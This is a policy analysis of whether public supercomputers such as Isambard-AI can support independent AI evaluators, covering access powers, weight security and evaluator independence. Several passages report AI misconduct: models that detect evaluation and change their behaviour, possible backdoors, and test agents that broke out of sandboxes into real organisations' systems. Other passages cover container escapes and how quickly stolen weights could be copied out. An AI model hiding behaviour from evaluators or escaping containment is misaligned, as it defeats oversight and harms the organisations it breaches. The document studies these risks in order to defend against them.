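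In the United States, Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported doubts from Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, and critics' warnings about taxpayers' money going to Big Tech. Companies have provided much of their contribution to the pilot for free so far, but the worry that it trains future customers for them remains, because companies often use free credits to win customers.

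### Replies to the critique

Supporters usually defend the programmes on the grounds that researchers outside the companies need the computing. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* says that even top research universities struggle to afford it, and that smaller institutions also lack people with AI skills. DSIT found that public systems were so busy that some researchers went elsewhere or limited their ambitions.

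The University of Bristol reports that every call for Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. This is weaker evidence of need than it seems, because people ask for more of something when it is free. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society would add that researchers want so much computing partly because companies have persuaded them that the best AI research needs it. Still, controlled experiments on training data require chips, and safety researchers have already used Isambard-AI to run them.

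Defenders can also argue that the programmes train future evaluators. A student who learns to load a large model across a dozen GPUs, fine-tune it and measure the results has much of the technical skill that a testing body needs, even if the project had nothing to do with AI oversight. This is plausible, but AI companies value the same skills more highly and can usually pay better. Whether a programme adds to the supply of evaluators therefore depends on where its users go next. A survey of former users could show this.

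The third reply is that donated computing costs the state little. This reply applies mainly to NAIRR, since British and European governments paid for their own machines. Even there, a company can stop donating whenever its interests change.

None of these replies addresses the critics' question about what else the money could do. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society suggested scholarships for under-represented students, and research by lawyers, historians and community groups on AI's effects. They noted that NSF was already spending $220 million on AI research institutes and could direct more of it to neglected fields. Governments could fund both compute and these alternatives, but if the goal is oversight, the critics have a point about priorities.

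Testing open-weight models takes few GPU-hours but a lot of skilled labour, and AIRR's calls provide no money for wages. A 10,000-hour Gateway award is worth about £20,000, which wouldn't pay one engineer for a year. An evaluator without other funding might gain more from a modest salary grant than from a large compute allocation.

### Have the programmes achieved anything?

London Economics' official evaluation of AIRR is the most substantial so far. The results that have attracted attention concern speed, innovation and economic return, although the government had also asked the consultants to consider "safer AI". Without AIRR, some users would have rented chips or joined a company and others would have dropped the project, but users' own reports can't show who would have done which.

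UKRI could get a better answer from the lottery it uses when machine time runs short, because winners and losers in the same tier should be similar on average. If UKRI followed both groups for three years and compared their papers, products, jobs and released test results, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of the machine time. The main weakness would be the small sample, since each call funds few projects.

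NSF says the NAIRR pilot has demonstrated the impact of a national approach, citing counts of projects, partners and users, which measure activity rather than impact. An outside study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, draws on interviews with policymakers and experts in several countries to map existing programmes and make recommendations. It presents the question of how to judge a programme's wider public benefit as still under debate.

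The programmes will also leave different resources behind when their awards end. The UK will have Isambard-AI until about 2030, with a team that knows how to run it, and plans a network of National Supercomputing Centres to train users and look after datasets. The United States will have federal machines, a portal and trained people, but may not keep the company credits. The EU will have its factories' publicly funded supercomputers and support staff, but private operators will keep the gigafactories.

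Little of this is specific to evaluation. The Living Benchmarks Library promised in DSIT's roadmap is a set of typical research computing jobs that the government will use to decide which machines to buy next, not a shared set of tests for AI models. A comparable library of safety tests, with the main open-weight models ready to run on AIRR and a few permanent staff to maintain them, would use very little of the system's capacity.

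## Can public machines be used to test closed frontier models?

Public machines can do only part of the work of testing closed frontier models. They can run the tasks and grade the answers while the model runs on its developer's chips. To run the model itself, their operators would need the weights, which developers guard closely. OpenAI has allowed its models to run on at least one US government supercomputer, but for research at nuclear weapons laboratories rather than independent testing. Open-weight models don't have this barrier, though the best of them trail the best closed models by about four months.

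### Remote testing and local testing

In remote testing, the model stays on the developer's servers. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, a tester builds an imitation network out of virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A control program sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command in the imitation network and returns the result to the model, which then sends its next command. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

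Testing a closed frontier model can take thousands of GPU-hours, nearly all of them on the developer's chips. The tester needs ordinary processors to run virtual machines and perhaps a few GPU-hours for grading.

Public GPUs still help remote testers in two ways. Testers can use them to run an open-weight model that grades answers, instead of paying a commercial developer for grading. They can also debug their tasks on an open-weight model in advance, which matters because outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a new model.

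In local testing, the developer hands over the weights and the model runs entirely on the tester's machine. The developer can't see the questions, slow the service or change the model halfway through, and the tester can record activations or fine-tune the model without a special interface. But the tester also needs software that can run the weights, and the developer's own software may be written for chips the tester's machine doesn't have. Google, for example, runs its models largely on chips it designed.

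Local testing can also miss part of the product. Customers use a model together with hidden instructions, filters and monitoring, and testing the weights alone doesn't show how well those work. Even with a copy of the weights, a tester needs remote access to the released service to find out whether criminals can misuse it.

A large drawback of local testing is that it creates a second copy of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues warned that wider access raises the risk of a leak or theft, which nobody can reverse. They pointed to "structured access", in which outsiders work with a model through a cloud interface. That protects the weights but exposes the tests to the developer, which could log the questions and train its next model on them.

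Neither kind of access guarantees a reliable result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem.

### Who has a right to test?

Of the three government testers, only the EU's can compel a developer to cooperate.

| Tester | Basis | Can it compel access? | Kind of access |
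|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Article 92 of the AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Programming interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure |
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary cooperation | No | Whatever the developer offers |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are insufficient to show whether the provider complies with the Act, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3%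 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. The final text keeps the draft's references to weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that their questions are not exposed.

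The Commission may also set minimum speeds for the service. If it does, the developer has to supply enough computing for the test, so the AI Office could run a large remote evaluation with few GPUs of its own.

The regulation does not say where the weights would be held. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on a European machine or a session on the developer's servers, and the Commission has to specify the means of access in each request. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a provider could argue that a copy is more than the Commission needs. If the Commission did want a copy, it would need a machine for it, and EuroHPC has not set aside any machine time for the AI Office.

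The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months and whether they have, or can use, proper information security. A university team planning to use a shared supercomputer would probably have to show that it was secure enough.

The AI Office has started with formal requests for information. It sent the first ones in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.

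The EU's AI Office is still working out how to do some of its evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators don't need a copy of the weights or a public supercomputer, but they do need some control over what they publish. The AI Office asks when a provider should be able to redact or delay a report.

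Political pressure may also affect how the Commission uses its powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act.

The British experience suggests that voluntary cooperation can sometimes give testers access sooner than legal powers. By May 2026, before the EU's powers applied, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but they had not got as far as discussing access. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But AISI has no legal power to demand anything, so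 a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse further testing.

The American agreements are similar. CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes as not legally binding. Updated versions remain in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

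The public learns less and less from this work. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It has not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check what access developers have agreed to give.

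### Have weights ever moved to a government machine?

Public machines have been used to test closed frontier models at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. By August, Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A GPU can run a model only if the weights are in its memory, so OpenAI's weights must have been on the government's machine. The laboratory's scientists may still have been unable to read them, because OpenAI could have encrypted the stored files or restricted who could open them.

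The European machines Isambard-AI and JUPITER use the same type of chip as Venado, the GH200, so they could probably run a model like o3 if its developer agreed and the operators could protect the model.

The scientists at Los Alamos were using the model, not auditing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) gives the purpose as national security research, and scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. Los Alamos had earlier worked with OpenAI on safety and on assessing the reasoning of an older model, o1, so its staff could test a model on Venado. But they would struggle to meet the standard of independence used here, because they would be testing a partner's product on a classified network and could not freely publish the results.

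It is less clear whether a developer has ever handed over weights for testing. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, but NIST did not say whether the models run on government chips there. A developer could instead provide access through its own government-approved servers. In the UK, Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" that developers gave AISI, which could mean internal interfaces rather than a copy of the model.

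### Could a shared university machine protect the weights?

A machine like Isambard-AI is designed to be open so that thousands of researchers from many institutions can reach it over the internet. Williams and Alam described Isambard-AI's protections in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* in April 2024, when the Bristol team was preparing the service for its first AI users.

Users log in through their own institution with multi-factor authentication, and each belongs to a project with a fixed end date. They need a short-lived certificate to open a command line on the machine. Administrators connect through a separate, encrypted route and get only the permissions their jobs require. An off-site security centre receives logs from every system and can have the university cut the network connection. The team mainly wanted to limit the damage from a break-in and keep a reliable record of it.

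These are sensible protections for academic work. Williams and Alam list three kinds of threat: unauthorised access, service interruptions, and weaknesses such as power cuts or too many logins at once. They do not mention a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a file worth billions of dollars. Practice attacks and incident response plans were still being developed. The team has since had more than two years to improve its defences, and AISI, which already had a share of the machine in the 2024 plans, may have stricter arrangements of its own.

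An intruder with full use of Isambard-AI's external network links could copy a large model in minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 1,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 gigabits. The machine's 2024 design had two external links of 10 gigabits a second, which together could transfer the model in 400 seconds, or under seven minutes. The planned upgrade to two 100-gigabit links would cut that to 40 seconds. An intruder who used only 1% of the original connection to avoid notice would need about 11 hours. Security staff would have that long to spot the unusual traffic on a network where scientists routinely move enormous datasets.

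Los Alamos avoided much of this problem by moving Venado to a classified network, with access limited to three laboratories. Isambard-AI can't do the same without shutting out most of its users. An operator could reserve some nodes, encrypt their storage and block their outside connections, but the nodes might still share administrators, cooling and other equipment with the rest of the machine.

A small, separate machine might suit this work better. A machine with a hundred chips would be about 2% of the size of Isambard-AI and would have about 9,600 gigabytes of memory, enough for several copies of a trillion-weight model. At Isambard-AI's average cost of roughly $48,000 per chip, including the building, it would cost about $4.8 million before the extra security. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year and AISI's is about eight times as much, so AISI could afford such a machine far more easily.

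In other industries, companies can show auditors secret material without handing it over. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They define four levels of audit, each giving auditors more access and requiring less trust in the company than the one before. They think the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

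### Keeping agents inside the test

Weights can leak, and models under test can also break into outside systems. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests, because a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and more experience with such tests than a university computing centre does.

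In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume, and notify the government. A public machine's operator could adopt the same practices for agent tests.

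Remote testing makes containment harder, because something on the tester's side must stay connected to the developer's servers. The safest design gives that connection only to the control program and leaves the imitation network with no route to the outside, though an error in the control program could still open a route. In local testing, the operator can disconnect everything. But an agent that escapes from a test environment on the machine that runs it may be close to its own weights, so the operator should keep the weights and the test environment on separate nodes.

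Shared supercomputers usually isolate software with containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Isambard-AI's designers chose containers because AI developers are used to them. All the containers on a computer share the core of its operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw there can reach the others. A virtual machine has its own core and is a stronger barrier, but takes more work to set up. On a machine shared with hundreds of other projects, anyone running agents that are good at hacking would want the stronger barrier.

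Security monitoring is also more likely to wrongly flag agent tests as misuse, because an agent searching a simulated network for weak passwords can look much like an intruder searching the real one.

### What open-weight models allow

Most of these difficulties do not arise with open-weight models, because the weights are already public and no developer has to agree to the test. A tester can also keep a version for years and rerun old tests on it. Agents still need containment, and a model that a tester has deliberately made more dangerous still needs protection from theft.

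The main technical requirement is memory. A model with a trillion weights fills 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Each GPU in Isambard-AI's early nodes has 96 gigabytes, so the weights need at least 11 chips:

1,000 GB ÷ 96 GB = 10.4, rounded up to 11

Isambard-AI has four chips in each node, so in practice the tester would reserve three nodes. The table shows how the number changes with the precision of the weights.

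| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Minimum chips | Nodes | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 21 | 6 | 304 GB |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 11 | 3 | 152 GB |
| 4 | 500 GB | 6 | 2 | 268 GB |

Running a model at lower precision requires fewer chips but changes the model slightly, so a careful tester would check some of the results at the precision the developer recommends.

The memory left over has to hold the cache of what the model has already read. In the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so an agent task that has reached 100,000 tokens needs about 52 gigabytes. If a trillion-weight model needed the same, three nodes would have room for only two attempts at once, and twenty would take six nodes. Some newer models compress the cache heavily and would need much less.

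Even six nodes contain only 24 chips, which a public programme can easily spare. Running them for a month would use about 17,000 GPU-hours, more than a British Gateway award but within the range of EuroHPC's Fast Lane.

The bigger limitation is that the tester examines a different model from the one most people use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If a tester finds that an open model can help with a serious cyberattack, closed models have probably had that ability for about four months. Waiting for machine time can add weeks to that delay, unless the tester already has an allocation.

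The four-month gap is an average across many abilities, and it may be wider in some dangerous ones. The average also can't include models that companies use internally and have not announced.

When AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can expect an open model to reach the same level a few months later. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after its release, so testing open models is worthwhile in its own right.

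Tests on open models can't replace an inspection of a particular closed model. Two models with the same score on a hacking test may have learned from different data and gone through different safety training, and only one of them might have a backdoor. Finding no backdoor in an open model therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's latest model has one.

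## Does public compute make evaluators more independent than the alternatives?

Public compute makes evaluators less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on a government. For testing open-weight models, it is usually better than donated credits, which the donor need not renew. A cash grant that lets evaluators rent machines can give them at least as much freedom as public compute. For closed models, the developer still decides who may test, and reports in autumn 2026 suggested that the US government can influence that decision.

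### Authority over the test and over the machine

Adan and colleagues divide power over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority, and an evaluator can have one without the other. Design authority belongs to whoever decides what to test, which harms count, how to score the answers and what the results mean. Infrastructure authority belongs to whoever controls the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

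Design authority also comes in degrees. An institute has framework authority if it sets the rules of a test, and only content authority if it adds questions or translations under someone else's rules. The two kinds of power can be combined in four ways.

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure, at least partly | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator leads the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
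| **Others lead the design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The PAAI framework covers power, access (the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, and for how long), adequacy (whether the test is rigorous and suits its setting) and independence. Independence in the top left corner is "constrained" because the evaluator can still run out of money.

Under a rule in the framework that matters a lot for public compute, evaluators control their infrastructure if they control the resources for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. A foundation's cash grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resource. Credits from a cloud company count as partial control because the company can take them back.

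### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to evaluations of AI in African languages and settings between November 2022 and December 2025. They started from more than 200 sources and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and discussed their differences until they agreed.

| What African participants controlled | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|
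| Design and infrastructure | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| Design and part of the infrastructure | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| Design only | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Part of the design | Kenya in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Neither | Kenya in a joint multilingual test | None |
| Design of a review that ran no models | Two projects | Covers the review only |
| Neither, with no African author in design or analysis | Two projects | Not assessed |

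The two highly independent projects were small. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the study's roughly 20 GPU-hours. The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models on them with university computers and ordinary paid cloud accounts.

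Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, is an example of the more common position, in which evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test. An African research community designed the test, but the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and ran on those companies' services. OpenAI gave free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published what it found, but it could see only the models' answers, and either company could have ended its access.

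Design authority alone brought no more than partial independence in any of the 12 projects. Adan and colleagues concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases still add the finding about design authority.

The coding rules also seem to determine that finding. A project is graded "partial" if it controls its design and publication but relies on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, and "high" only if it also controls how the tests are run. A project with design authority alone could not have been graded "high", whatever happened to it.

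The cases are better evidence about how evaluators get their computing. All 12 projects ran on time-limited resources, and IrokoBench combined five short-term sources. But the case descriptions mention no provider that cut off a project or blocked a paper, so the framework measures how exposed evaluators are to their suppliers, not how often suppliers abuse that exposure. Published projects can't show how often that happens, because a team that lost its credits halfway might never have published.

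### Joint tests by national institutes

The African pattern could simply reflect the shortage of machines in poor regions. To check, Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises that an international network of government AI testing bodies, most of them from rich countries, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Ten institutes took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which gives 29 records of an institute's role in an exercise.

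The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Seven of the 29 records don't show whether the institute ran any tests, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. In 13 of the other 22, the institute ran at least some tests itself. According to the published reports, Kenya and Canada never did. Canada is a high-income country, so a lack of money can't fully explain why some institutes don't run tests.

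In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. The records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

Kenya would have needed very little computing to repeat part of the February 2025 exercise. The exercise used over 6,000 translated prompts and two open-weight models, including Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2. If each answer were 500 tokens long, one Isambard-AI chip could run all the prompts through Gemma in about an hour, even at 5% of its peak speed. A tiny public compute award would have been enough, if Kenya had been eligible for one.

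Control of the scoring was harder to get and possibly more important. In the July exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the graders, and free GPUs would not have given them any. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this lack of control caused the errors.

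### Four ways to supply an evaluator

An evaluator can get compute from a state-owned machine, a cloud company paid with public money, donated credits, or the developer of the model it is testing. The table compares typical terms, though contracts vary.

| | State-owned machine | Cloud rented with public money | Credits donated by companies | Access supplied by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
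| Who can withdraw it? | The funding agency or ministers | The funder, or the cloud company within its contract | The donor | The developer |
| Who can see the work? | The operator, and reviewers who read the application | The cloud company, as far as the contract and encryption allow | The donor, if the work runs on its systems | The developer, unless it switches off logging |
| Does it renew? | Usually by a new application after 3 to 12 months | For as long as the grant or contract lasts | By a new application, at the donor's discretion | Usually by negotiation for each model |
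| Who controls publication? | Usually the evaluator, who must report and acknowledge the support | Usually the evaluator | Mostly undisclosed | Whatever the agreement says |
| What do 100,000 GPU-hours cost? | About $190,000, paid by the state | $200,000 to $500,000 | Nothing for the evaluator | Little, because the developer runs the model |

State-owned computers protect evaluators from the companies they test, but not completely from interruption. UKRI's Open Access call lets the government pause a project for urgent national needs. By Adan and colleagues' rule, such an award would probably count as partial control, the same grade as a company's compute credits. Unlike an AI company, however, a ministry has little reason to care whether a particular chatbot fails a test, unless it has invested in the chatbot's developer or promised voters that the developer will succeed.

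Cloud services bought with a grant do better under the same rule. The SAfriSenti team used Amazon's cloud and a paid Google service, and Adan and colleagues still counted the team's infrastructure as its own. A paying customer can spend its money with another supplier, which a team using free credits can't do. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop leading models or host them for others. A team testing Claude on Amazon's cloud would be renting from the company that runs a very large data centre for Anthropic. Smaller cloud companies have fewer of these ties.

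Credits from companies come with the vaguest terms. Adan and colleagues read the public rules of the programmes that the African projects used.

| Programme | How long it lasts | What it says about publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research credits | By project; length not disclosed; new application at OpenAI's discretion | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's research credits | By project; new application needed | Not disclosed |
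| Amazon's research credits | 12 months; competitive reapplication | Not disclosed |
| Google's research credits | Expire each cycle; competitive reapplication | Not disclosed |
| Hewlett Foundation grant | By grant; several years possible | Generally permissive |
| Lacuna Fund grant, for datasets | By grant; competitive | Data and results must be public |

Where a programme does not mention publication, private contracts may still give researchers full freedom to publish. But none of these programmes promises long-term support that renews automatically, and an evaluator who has to apply again next year may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company. The company pledges to NAIRR have a similar weakness, although researchers apply to a public programme instead of the company.

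Access from the developer is the cheapest option and, for closed models, usually the only one, but it is also the easiest to lose. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. AISI said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

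On 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Owning Isambard-AI would not have given AISI access to the models it needed to test.

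### What 100,000 GPU-hours cost

A tester would need roughly 100,000 GPU-hours a year to examine ten open-weight models. Published estimates of the price differ by more than a factor of two.

| Basis | Price per hour | 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, spread over its expected life | About $1.90 | $190,000 |
| Epoch AI's rental price for Grok 4's training | About $2 | $200,000 |
| Upper rent that Denain and Wu used for two Chinese developers | $3 | $300,000 |
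| Nvidia H100, as assumed by Maiwald and colleagues | $4 | $400,000 |
| Nvidia H200, as assumed by Maiwald and colleagues | $5 | $500,000 |

The last two prices are the most recent. They are working assumptions that Maiwald and colleagues used in autumn 2026 to convert computing into dollars, not supplier quotes. The H200 costs more partly because it has more memory. A research group renting eight chips for a month should also expect to pay more per chip per hour than a developer renting thousands for years.

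Even the highest price is small for a government. CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, so 100,000 H100-hours at $4 each would take 4% of it. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At $4 an hour, that sum would rent about 39 million H100-hours, as many GPU-hours as Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. AISI could therefore rent what it needs for testing if it lost its share of the public machines.

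A university team or a small charity couldn't do the same. $400,000 is probably comparable to the salaries of a small team, and few research grants cover both. Public compute is most useful to these evaluators, if they can get it.

Small evaluations don't have this problem. Sunbird's 20 GPU-hours would cost about $80 at $4 each. Almost any grant could pay for that much compute on infrastructure the evaluator controls, and applying for supercomputer time may take more effort than it saves.

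### Who does AISI answer to?

In Britain, the department that promised AISI its own track on AIRR was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. DSIT's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute and a government agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that the government planned similar agreements with other leading companies.

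DSIT therefore courted a company whose models its own institute tested. The press release also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had limited AISI's design authority by narrowing what it was supposed to look for, though they had not interfered with its test results.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved with it.

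A different department from AISI's now pays for Isambard-AI. In their paper, Maiwald and colleagues thank the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade for funding it through UKRI. That department now covers everything from AI regulation to research funding, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. AISI staff have used Isambard-AI, as several of them co-wrote the paper.

This split removes part of the conflict of interest, because the department that funds AI start-ups and research no longer runs the institute that tests AI models. But the Cabinet Office now leads the adoption of AI across the Civil Service, so AISI is in the same department as officials whose job is to get the government using AI products. If AISI found a serious fault in a chatbot that the Civil Service was about to adopt, the finding would embarrass AISI's own department.

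The split also makes AISI newly dependent on the business department for its machine time. A department that no longer exists guaranteed that time in a policy document, without giving a figure. The business department could keep the promise, scale it back or dispute what it meant. Reorganisations cause trouble even when everybody means well, and the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, warned that moving responsibilities again would bring more uncertainty and a loss of focus.

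AISI's record shows little sign that these ties have softened its tests. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, says that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

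That record is reassuring, but it includes only what AISI has made public. The institute passes the problems it finds to the companies so that they can fix them. In a demonstration for the newspaper, staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. Withholding the name may well have been the right decision, but it means outsiders can't check whether AISI treats companies with government partnerships the same way as other companies.

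### Can one government both fund AI and check it?

People who worry about concentrated power can reasonably argue for public compute or against it.

The argument for public compute rests on the advantages AI companies already have, which are the models, the largest machines and most of the skilled staff. If they also supply the computing for outside tests, evaluators can work only with their permission. Public machines take away one of these advantages by giving evaluators computing that the companies don't control. A government also has to answer to parliament and the courts in ways that a company donating credits does not. In Britain, evaluators are somewhat further removed from ministers because UKRI runs the public calls and universities operate the machines.

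The argument against it is that the governments providing compute have their own interests in AI companies. The UK gives computing time to start-ups that it also invests in, on a system that AISI shares. In the EU, the European Commission sits on the board of EuroHPC, promotes the gigafactories as a way to catch up in AI, and supervises AI models through the AI Office. Such a government might go easy on a company it supports, be hard on one it dislikes, or refuse computing time to researchers who criticise it. The reported American request to OpenAI and Anthropic, if accurate, is a case of a government using its influence over developers to decide who else may test their models.

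Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but neither gives much weight to how small a job testing is. A state that trains its own frontier model needs a huge machine and has a product to defend, whereas setting aside 100,000 GPU-hours for evaluators takes very little compute and gives the state no control over AI development. The danger therefore comes mainly from governments' industrial programmes and would exist even if no evaluators used the machines. Evaluators become vulnerable when the officials who run those programmes also allocate the evaluators' GPU-hours.

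A second supplier would reduce this risk, because a team that can use either a public machine or a commercial cloud can keep working if one refuses access. But a backup helps only if it could support the whole project, and having several limited suppliers isn't enough. IrokoBench had five sources of support, each with a time limit and its own application, and none of them secured the project's future.

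Countries can also provide backup compute for each other's evaluators. UK ministers, for example, have no say over the EuroHPC machines that some British teams may be able to use. The joint exercises suggest that such cooperation works best when each institute can run the tests itself, because an institute that only contributes questions learns just what the lead institute chooses to report.

### Designs closer to the purpose

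Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions that anyone can check. Each evaluator should lead part of the test, including its scoring, and should get computing and model access directly rather than through a partner's platform. The terms should be in writing and last several years. The tasks should reflect the risks that participants face, and evaluators should be free to publish separately and reuse the tools they helped build.

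They add that lasting evaluation needs dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. None of the African projects had all three, though Kenya's institute had the team and the mandate. AISI, with roughly 100 staff, comes about as close as any public body to having all three, but it serves the British government rather than evaluators in general.

AISI can pass on some of its advantages, as it did when it lent Geodesic Research time on Isambard-AI. O'Brien and colleagues say their study would not have been possible without that time, though losing their donated model credits or philanthropic funding could also have stopped or delayed it.

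AISI supports outside researchers more formally through its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with human intentions. Governments, charities and companies contributed, and Amazon Web Services gave computing credits. Anthropic was one of the first backers, and OpenAI joined later.

Pooling the money gives researchers some protection from donors. They apply to AISI rather than to Amazon or Anthropic, so a donor who disliked one result could retaliate only by leaving a fund that supports much other research. But the credits are still spent on one company's cloud, and AISI decides which research questions the fund supports.

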